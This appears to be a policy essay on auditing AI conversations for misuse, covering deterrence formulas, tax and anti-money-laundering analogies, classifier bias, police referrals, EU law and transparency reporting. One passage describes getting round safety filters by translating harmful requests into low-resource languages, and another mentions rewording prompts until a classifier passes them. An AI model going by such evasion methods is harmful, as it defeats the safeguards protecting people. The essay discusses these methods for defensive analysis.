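Suppose that a misuser gains G from an act of misuse. The provider audits a random fraction a of such conversations, a reviewer who reads one recognises the misuse with probability r, and the penalty is F. The misuser then expects to lose a × r × F, so misuse stops paying when

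a × r × F ≥ G, or a ≥ G / (r × F).

| Gain | Recognition | Penalty | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 200%, which is impossible |

In the third row, the misuser loses only 10 from a ban because new accounts are cheap, so the provider would have to audit every case to deter misuse. If accounts become even cheaper, auditing every case will not be enough.

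Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, derive a similar formula for people who claim benefits. One of their examples is an American programme that pays only applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The audit rate that removes the expected gain from a false claim is the extra money the claim brings, divided by the penalty. Their audits always detect a lie, so r is 1. In this model, adjusting the audit rates after seeing the claims gives the auditor no advantage if no single applicant can change the overall pattern of claims. That suggests a provider could fix its rates in advance, although an organised group with thousands of accounts might be large enough to change that pattern.

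Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence, because people who expect punishment anyway have less reason to behave. dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, build this into a model of money laundering, in which a customer compares the chance of a report if guilty with the chance if innocent. With f as the probability that a reviewer wrongly condemns permitted use, the condition becomes

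a × (r − f) × F ≥ G.

If f is 0.05, the rate in the first row of the table rises from 10% to about 11%. The rate rises much more for ambiguous usage. A reviewer who sees only the database-wiping messages from the offboarding conversation will find administrators guilty as often as intruders. In that case r equals f, so no audit rate deters anyone unless the reviewer can also ask for outside evidence, as a tax inspector asks for receipts.

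Auditing 10% of 2 million conversations would take 200,000 reviews. Spreading 1,000 reviews evenly across those conversations gives an audit rate of 0.05%, which deters only people who stand to gain less than 0.025. Human audits can therefore deter misuse only within a small group. If 10,000 accounts had verified access to the riskiest tools, 1,000 audits would cover a tenth of them. These users also have more to lose from a ban.

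### Why the choice should be unpredictable

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies how an auditor should spread limited inspections over many targets. Its example is a hospital that checks whether employees had good reason to open patients' records. The auditor commits to a probability of inspecting each target and to a level of punishment, and the adversary then attacks whichever target would benefit them most.

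A simple example shows why random audits help. Suppose a provider can audit either coding or biology conversations each day, but not both. Suppose also that a reviewer always recognises misuse and that the penalty for being caught is 10. A misuser would gain 6 from coding and 4 from biology.

| Policy | Misuser's best choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always audit coding | Biology | 4 |
| Always audit biology | Coding | 6 |
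| Audit each with a 50% chance | Coding | 1 |
| Audit coding with a 60% chance, biology with 40% | Neither is worth anything | 0 |

All four policies take the same amount of work. A fixed timetable that alternates between the two would fail like the first two policies, because the misuser could wait for the right day.

The auditor in this model can publish the probabilities and only has to keep the result of each draw secret. Blocki and colleagues assume that adversaries will learn the policy anyway by watching, and they apply the security principle that a defence should work even when attackers know how it operates. By contrast, a provider that always reviews the 1,000 highest-scoring cases depends on misusers never finding out what raises a score.

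Their model also counts harsh punishment as a loss to the auditor, since hospital staff who fear fines may get less work done. Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties can only help the auditor, but they assume that audits never condemn an honest person and that punishing does the auditor no harm. The hospital model fits AI providers better, because some bans will always fall on honest users. A sequel, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), allows for a separate punishment for each target and several specialised auditors, which would suit a provider whose biologists cannot judge malware.

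### How tax authorities combine targeted and random audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs two separate kinds of audit. Operational audits target returns that look wrong and concentrate on specific issues. For the National Research Program, the IRS chooses about 15,000 returns a year by stratified random sampling, and examiners review each one almost line by line. The IRS uses these random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time. It also uses them, rather than the operational audits, to train the scoring system that selects returns for operational audits.

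Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they knew the result of every return, and used each method to select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Results arrived a year late, as they do in practice. One method sorted returns into bands by predicted risk, drew more often from the riskier bands, and chose at random within each band. Weighting the results as Pinterest does gives an unbiased estimate.

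| Method | Extra tax found | Average error in the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that changed little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, with about a tenth chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random within risk bands | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

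The first three methods found similar amounts of tax, within the margin of error, and each found more than three times as much as random selection. Henderson and colleagues favour the risk bands, because government agencies often need estimates that are right on average. But such an estimate can still be badly wrong in a single run. Combining the average error with the spread gives a typical error of about 25% for the risk bands, 19% for the highest predicted amounts and 10% for the mixture with a random tenth. A provider without a legal duty to produce unbiased figures might reasonably prefer the mixture, though its bias may not stay small when misuse changes.

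Misuse is also much rarer than mistakes on tax returns. Nearly half of the random audits led to a correction of at least $200, while only about 1 in 900 of the unclassified conversations in the example is misuse. If a provider chose 100 of its 1,000 reviews at random, it would find a case of misuse among those 100 about once every nine rounds. The taxpayers in the experiment had also filed their returns years before, so they could not adapt to the method.

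Tax examiners miss a lot even when they go through a return line by line. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 2024 that the IRS raises its estimate of underreported individual tax from $145 billion to $278 billion to account for what examiners fail to detect. If the adjustment is right, examiners find only about 52% of the underreported tax, close to the recognition rate of 0.5 assumed above.

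Independent records seem to improve the accuracy of tax reporting more than audits do. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that people report wages, which their employers also report, with 99% accuracy. For income with little or no outside reporting, the misreporting rate is about 55%. Johnson adds that the official projection for 2022 still draws on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. Patterns of AI misuse change too fast for a provider to rely on audits that old, so it would do better to audit a small sample every week than a large one every few years.

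Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*, use random audits to estimate how audits affect taxpayers in general, including those the IRS never examines. A provider could measure deterrence with the split-account test described earlier, by auditing one half of its accounts more often than the other.

### When fear of penalties produces too many reports

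Reviewers have to decide what to pass on, and banks show how penalties can distort that decision. American banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering. A bank can face a large fine for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but it pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, works out what follows. The bank will file a report whenever

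probability of laundering × chance that the government discovers it × fine > cost of a report.

Suppose a report costs a bank $100 and the government discovers one in ten of the laundering transactions that banks don't report. If the fine is $1 million, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 0.1% chance of being laundering. If the fine is $10 million, that threshold falls to 0.01%. In the extreme case, the bank reports every transaction, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported none.

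The American figures fit this account. Takáts cites estimates that fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Annual reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell, although the estimated amount of laundering was stable. But these are national totals over a few years, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases.

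Evidence from Italy is mixed. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the supervisor followed up with a reprimand or a penalty. Both high-quality and poor reports increased. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues studied 2009 to 2012, after Italy told banks to rely more on their own judgement, and concluded that false reports probably rose while missed laundering fell. Both findings are compatible with Takáts's model, in which prosecutions rise with fines until the fines become excessive, then fall.

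Investigators use the reports. Banks and other businesses filed a record 4.1 million in 2025, and nearly 80% of the IRS's criminal investigations had a main suspect who appeared in one, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). The archive is therefore useful for looking up a name, but these figures don't show how often a report led investigators to somebody new. GAO found that law enforcement had opened only about 5.4% of the mandatory reports on large cash transactions in the main federal database between 2014 and 2023. The US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN (2025), quoted a senior official who warned against "overwhelming the system with noise". A FinCEN (2026) proposal would shift the focus of banks' programmes from technical compliance to useful information.

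An AI provider can create the same problem among its own staff. A reviewer who is blamed for every miss but never for a false alarm will escalate nearly everything. A customer's security team that fears losing its access will do the same. Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. Inside a company, managers could score reviewers on both kinds of error, or limit each team's urgent escalations per week so that reviewers must decide which cases matter most.

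### AI reviewers, human error and privacy

A language model can read far more than people can, which makes a 10% audit rate practical. Suppose that a model reads a random 200,000 of the 2 million conversations, recognises half of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of permitted use. The sample contains about 220 cases of misuse, so the model flags 110 of them along with about 2,000 permitted conversations. People should confirm a flag before the provider closes an account, but 2,110 flags are more than twice what they can read. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, there would be about 910 flags, which is just within the number they can read.

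A penalty follows only if the model flags the misuse and a person confirms it. If the model flags half of the misuse and people confirm 80% of what it flags, r is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the audit rate needed in the earlier example rises from 10% to 12.5%. Organised misusers can also test their wording on a similar model until it passes, so people should also review a small random sample of the conversations that the model cleared.

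To measure reviewers' errors, a provider can plant conversations with known answers in the queue. If reviewers recognise 50 of 100 planted cases of misuse, their true recognition rate is probably between 40% and 60%, so the audit rate needed is between about 8% and 12.5%. The planted cases should include both disguised misuse and blunt requests, or the test will overstate how much misuse reviewers recognise. They should also include harmless conversations that look bad, because reviewers often disagree, and even when they agree they may be wrong.

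Random audits also intrude on innocent people. In the example, reviewers would open about 900 innocent conversations for each case of misuse, and 10,000 for each case in the low-scoring group. Some would contain medical problems, legal disputes or business plans. Henderson and colleagues note that a tax audit that finds nothing can seem unfair and may harm later compliance. Audited taxpayers at least know that an examiner has read their return, whereas AI users may never learn that a reviewer has read their conversations.

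A provider can account for the intrusion by adding it to the cost of a review. If the provider values the intrusion at 3, the cost rises from 2 to 5, and the lower end of the review band rises from 0.002 to 0.005. This is a reason not to read low-scoring conversations to catch individual misusers, but it is not a reason to avoid reading a small sample to measure how many there are.

A provider should run two separate random audits, one for measurement and one for deterrence. The first should be an anonymous sample of all the unclassified conversations the provider keeps. The provider can remove account details before anyone reads the sample and restore them only if two reviewers agree that a conversation shows grave harm. The second audit must identify users, because an audit deters them only if it can have consequences for them. It should sample only users who accepted audits as a condition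 of access to riskier tools. A provider that has promised to open only flagged conversations must change that promise before starting either audit.

### Dividing 1,000 reviews

The provider in the example might divide its budget like this:

| Reviews | How to choose them | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | Highest expected harm per minute of review, with sessions still running first | They prevent the most damage |
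| 200 | At random from accounts with verified access to the riskiest tools | If there are 2,000 such accounts, this reaches the 10% that deters |
| 200 | At random from the whole unclassified share, without names | They measure misuse and can turn up kinds that no system recognises |
| 100 | At random from conversations unlike the training data | They give the classifier labels it can learn from |
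| 50 | Planted cases, half of them harmful | They measure how often reviewers are wrong |

These numbers are judgement calls, and some would change with circumstances. Reading an account takes longer than reading one conversation, so a real provider would allocate reviewers' time in minutes. If verified access grew to 20,000 accounts, 200 audits would reach only 1% of them, and a model would have to read them first. A provider with a new classifier might double the 100 reviews of unfamiliar conversations for a few months.

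The 450 reviews chosen for expected harm will account for nearly all the misuse that reviewers find, while the 200 anonymous ones will usually contain none. Short-staffed managers will therefore be tempted to cut the anonymous sample first. The IRS is under similar strain. It lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*, and Henderson and colleagues had already described pressure to shrink its random programme. But fifteen rounds of the anonymous sample give 3,000 conversations, enough to support the upper limit of about 0.1% calculated earlier if none of them is misuse. The other 800 reviews cannot establish that limit, however many misusers they catch.

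## Notice, appeal and public reporting

A provider will sometimes restrict, ban or report someone whose usage it has misunderstood, however it divides its reviews. That person deserves an explanation and a way to object. These mistakes will probably affect some groups of users more than others.

### Who ends up in doubt

A classifier that declines its doubtful cases usually makes fewer mistakes on the rest. However, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstention can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups. Suppose a provider receives 900 permitted requests in standard English and 100 in a dialect, and its classifier has learned to treat some common dialect words as signs of abuse. Many of its mistakes about dialect speakers are then confident ones, so it doesn't abstain on them. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

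| | Standard English | Dialect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct without abstention | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Sent for review | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Correct among the rest | 98% | 50% | 94% |

Overall accuracy rises by seven points, but accuracy for dialect speakers falls by ten, because the classifier withholds 30 of its 60 correct answers about them and only 10 of its 40 wrong ones. Dialect speakers also wait for a review more than twice as often as other users, and strangers read more of their conversations.

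The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) attributes the effect to spurious correlations, which are features that accompany a label in the training data without causing it. One remedy is to train the classifier to do well on the group it serves worst instead of on average. Abstention can still work well if the classifier is equally accurate for every group when it labels everything, so a provider should compare its accuracy across groups before setting a review band.

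Real classifiers have made mistakes like those in the example. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets. One classifier flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% for tweets in English more typical of white Americans. The biased labels came from human raters. Raters called fewer of the tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect, so missing context probably caused part of the problem.

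Moderation errors can also differ by language. A 2022 review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that, among posts about the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza, Meta had wrongly removed more in Arabic and missed more violations in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

AI safeguards have had similar gaps. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. GPT-4 answered under 1% of the requests in English, but 79% when the researchers could try several of the other languages. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024) concluded that the safety classifiers of the time still handled toxic text in other languages poorly. Providers have replaced those models, but no large provider appears to publish error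 rates by language or dialect for its current classifiers. Unlike most honest users, misusers can switch to whichever language the provider monitors least.

### What each action should require

The more an action hurts an innocent user, the stronger the evidence for it should be. The earlier cost comparison extends to any action. If W is the harm the action does to an innocent user and V the harm it prevents if the user is a misuser, the provider should take it when

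p > W / (W + V).

Suppose for simplicity that every action prevents a harm of 100.

| Action | Harm to an innocent user | Take it if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Silent log entry | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Delay for a further check | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Answer from a weaker model | 5 | 4.8% |
| Suspension with a quick appeal | 100 | 50% |
| Permanent ban | 900 | 90% |

In the worked example, where p is 0.79%, a single flag would justify at most a log entry or a short delay. To justify a ban, the provider would usually need a long account history and a human reviewer, plus a fact from outside the conversation if the usage is ambiguous.

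A high probability may not be enough for a ban. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Any one spectator is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, but it would be unjust to make that person pay damages, because nobody has evidence of what that person did. Similarly, if most unverified accounts that ask for a database wipe belong to intruders, a provider can reasonably refuse the request from every unverified account, but it should not ban any of those accounts without evidence about that particular account.

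### When a provider calls the police

Reports to the police are harder to fit on this scale, because they can prevent so much harm. If reporting a real attacker prevents 100,000 units of harm and a police visit does 1,000 units of harm to an innocent user, the formula justifies reporting anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being an attacker. As many as 99 in 100 visits could then be to innocent people. The provider also can't control how the police respond, and officers who receive too many such reports may stop taking them seriously, as investigators might with banks' suspicious activity reports.

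Several cases from 2026 show how Anthropic makes this decision. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) describes three of them, retelling the San Francisco Standard's reporting on police records. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) adds details of the August case. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) covers an arrest in Florida, and New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) covers the latest case.

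| Month | What the user wrote | What Anthropic did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | A man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, said he would come to the office with a pistol | Told police, and its employee thought the threat credible | He kept his account |
| July | A user threatened to bomb the headquarters that afternoon | Told police the next day, though its analyst doubted the threat | Unclear |
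| August | A man said he had bought a rifle and named the chief executive as his target | Told police the following Tuesday and banned him | He said he was joking, and police had not arrested him by early September |
| September | A woman said she would "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office, then that she had a new gun | Told police after an automated flag and a human review | Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge |
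| November | A man in South Korea threatened to blow up the headquarters | Told the FBI, according to local reports | Police searched his home, found nothing dangerous and closed the case |

The Florida woman told investigators that she used AI like a diary. In the South Korean case, a tactical unit stood by during the search. According to Kim (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, Anthropic passed on the man's message immediately, but he had written it on 24 November and the police did not arrive until 2 December. Eight days was a long delay if the danger was real, and having a tactical unit there was a lot of force if it wasn't.

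Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property, but the policy doesn't tell users when the company will do so. It is unclear how much the credibility of a threat matters, since Anthropic reported the July threat even though its own analyst doubted it. It is also unclear when Anthropic bans a user it reports. It reported the Oklahoma man without banning him, but it banned the August user, whose threat worried the Anthropic employee less. Reporting the Oklahoma man without a ban may have been sensible, because a ban doesn't disarm a user and an open account lets the company see further threats.

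In four of the five cases, the user threatened Anthropic itself. Any company would report threats against its staff, so these cases may show only that Anthropic acts as other victims do. Unlike most victims, though, Anthropic runs the service where the threat appeared and can give police the user's name and billing address. Only the Florida case bears on threats against outsiders, and one case can't establish a general rule.

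Even the number of reports is uncertain. Brinsa counts two referrals in six weeks, while Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counts at least three since August. The San Francisco Focal counts at least nine reports to San Francisco police during the year, five of which began in conversations with Claude or customer support. The American Prospect writes that Anthropic now routinely reports threats to police departments across the country, and quotes the company's description of a "person-of-interest process" that tracks worrying behaviour over time. Anthropic has not made public how a person stops being tracked.

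Users cannot find out by asking the model. In a study Brinsa describes, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno asked chatbots from Anthropic, Baidu and Meta between December 2025 and March 2026 who decides to involve the police. Two Claude models answered that they had no way to flag or report a conversation. Since June, Claude's hidden self-assessments have flagged conversations to Anthropic's staff, so the same answer from a current model would mislead users.

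Failing to report can be worse. OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 over conversations about violence but did not tell the Canadian police, because it judged that the case did not meet its threshold for reporting. In February 2026 the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had said in 2025 that a small team reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others, and that the team may take action (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). In April 2026 a lawsuit tested whether a court could order the company to block a particular user and preserve its internal logs, according to Hoodline (2026).

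A provider could publish its threshold for reporting threats without making it much easier to evade. It might promise to report a threat when the user names a target, there is some sign of preparation, such as a weapon, and two reviewers agree the threat is credible. It could set a 24-hour deadline for that decision. Someone planning an attack might avoid naming the target, but they can already guess that they should. A clear rule would also reassure people who write down violent thoughts to get rid of them. Without one, some may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have talked them down.

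### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most detailed rules on notice and appeal in online moderation. The duties it imposes vary by type of service and increase with the service's size.

| Type of service | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Online intermediaries in general, except small companies | Publish a yearly report on moderation, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools |
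| Hosting services, which store what users supply | Give reasons for removing content or suspending an account, and tell the authorities promptly about a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety |
| Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public | Accept complaints free of charge for six months, have qualified staff supervise the decisions, and cooperate with outside dispute bodies |
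| Designated services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Report twice a year, and give accuracy separately for each official EU language |

The statement of reasons must cover the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the outcome. A security tester who lost an account would then know which accusation to answer.

The Act applies only partly to AI assistants. Claude does not spread an ordinary conversation to the public as a social network would. A feature for publishing conversations or small programs fits the definition of a platform better. Anthropic accepts that some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act, and says it had well below 45 million EU users for the six months to October 2025. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also published a report for 2025. Google's report for the first half of 2025 lists Search,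 Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube as its designated services, but not its Gemini assistant.

If YouTube removes a European user's video, the user can therefore demand reasons and complain. A user who gets a refusal or a weaker answer from an AI assistant probably can't, because the provider has not removed anything the user stored there. EU data protection law may help users banned by a fully automated process, since it gives people a right to human involvement in some automated decisions with serious effects. Whether losing an AI account is serious enough will depend on the case.

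Readers may also learn less than they expect from the required error rate. In the worked example, the classifier wrongly flags 1% of permitted conversations, but 99.2% of its flags are wrong. A company could honestly report either number as its error rate. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, companies now fill in a common template, with figures by type of content, country and month, which at least makes reports easier to compare. The error rate would be much more useful if companies also stated what they divided by.

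### Do explanations help misusers?

Providers object that every explanation teaches misusers how to avoid the next block. How serious this is depends on what misusers could learn without an explanation. Suppose a request has 16 sentences and one of them triggers an immediate block. If the provider quotes that sentence in its notice, the misuser can reword it. If the provider says only that it blocked the request, the misuser can send half the sentences to learn which half contains the trigger, keep halving that part, and find the sentence in four tries. Keeping the reason secret therefore delays a determined misuser by a few minutes, but it may lead an honest user to give up after one attempt.

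A ban, by contrast, may be based on hundreds of conversations over several weeks, and a misuser would need another account and another few weeks for each experiment. A notice that listed the decisive messages would therefore reveal a lot that is hard to learn by trial and error. The provider can withhold those messages and still tell the user the date, the category of misuse, whether a person reviewed the decision and what evidence could reverse it. For example, "We closed this account for attempted intrusion into other people's systems; send proof of authorisation to appeal" gives a legitimate tester enough information to respond while revealing almost nothing new to an intruder.

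In a few cases, a provider should delay notifying the user. American law forbids banks to tell customers about a suspicious activity report, since a launderer who knew of it could move the money. A provider that has told police about a threat has a similar reason to delay notice, but only until the investigation ends. The man in South Korea presumably learned of the report when officers came to his door. Permanent secrecy is hard to justify, and Anthropic dropped its invisible limits on AI development within a day of the launch.

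Appeals can also supply missing evidence, because the person handling one can phone the network's owner to check whether the user was authorised. Independent researchers and speakers of less common languages need this more than large customers, who can call an account manager. The provider should give the appeal to someone other than the original reviewer, and should restore access while it decides unless the possible harm is grave.

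Anthropic's figures suggest that many bans are reversed on review. The company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

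The rise could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them. If its reviewers were right to overturn those 42,000 bans, at least that many bans were wrongful. If users who never appealed were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the total for the latest period would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably between the two, because a spammer with a thousand accounts has little reason to appeal, but some honest users will not bother or will not know how. Anthropic could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

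### What a public report should contain

People appeal only if they know that the provider acted against them and think the action is worth objecting to. A useful public report would also cover usage that the provider allowed, blocked or diverted without being sure how to classify it. The entries below are invented examples for a provider with 20 million conversations in the reporting period.

| Item | Example entry | What AI companies publish now |
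|---|---|---|
| Unclassified share | 2 million conversations, with the confidence the provider requires for a label | Apparently nothing |
| Treatment | 1.8 million allowed, 150,000 answered by a weaker model, 40,000 refused, 10,000 reviewed first | Occasional figures, such as the share of sessions affected when Fable 5 launched |
| Random audit | 3,000 read, with 6 cases of misuse and 30 unresolved | Accounts of single investigations |
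| Unseen usage | The share of traffic that no classifier scored or that the provider did not keep | Retention rules, but not the share |
| Appeals | Appeals, reversals and waiting times for each kind of action | Totals for bans, from Anthropic |
| Police reports | Number, type of target and outcome where known | Government requests for data, but no count of threats the company reported unasked |

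The audit entry needs a range because 30 conversations are unresolved, so the sample could contain from 6 to 36 cases of misuse. When sampling error is included, the misuse rate in the unclassified share could be from about 0.07% to 1.7%, or 1,500 to 33,000 conversations.

Anthropic already separates strong evidence from weak in its reports of child sexual abuse material. It sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that is meant to detect new ones. A match with a known image is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score, so the split helps readers judge the total. Companies could divide bans and police reports in the same way. They should also use the same units in every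 period. For the previous half-year, Anthropic counted 5,005 pieces of content instead of reports, so readers can't tell how much the number of reports grew.

Detailed reports could show misusers where a provider is weak. If a provider revealed that it couldn't classify a third of questions about a particular toxin, some people would try to exploit that gap. The provider could instead publish broad categories several months late and give the full figures to an outside auditor who must keep them confidential. The overall share of unclassified usage, the number of appeals and the number of reports to the police would be of little use to misusers, so the provider has no good security reason to withhold them.

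Publishing the unclassified share would also give companies an incentive to make it look small. A company could quickly reduce it by accepting less certain labels, but more conversations would then be wrongly labelled as permitted use or misuse. Companies should publish the confidence they require for a label alongside the unclassified share, note any change to that standard, and also audit random samples of labelled traffic.
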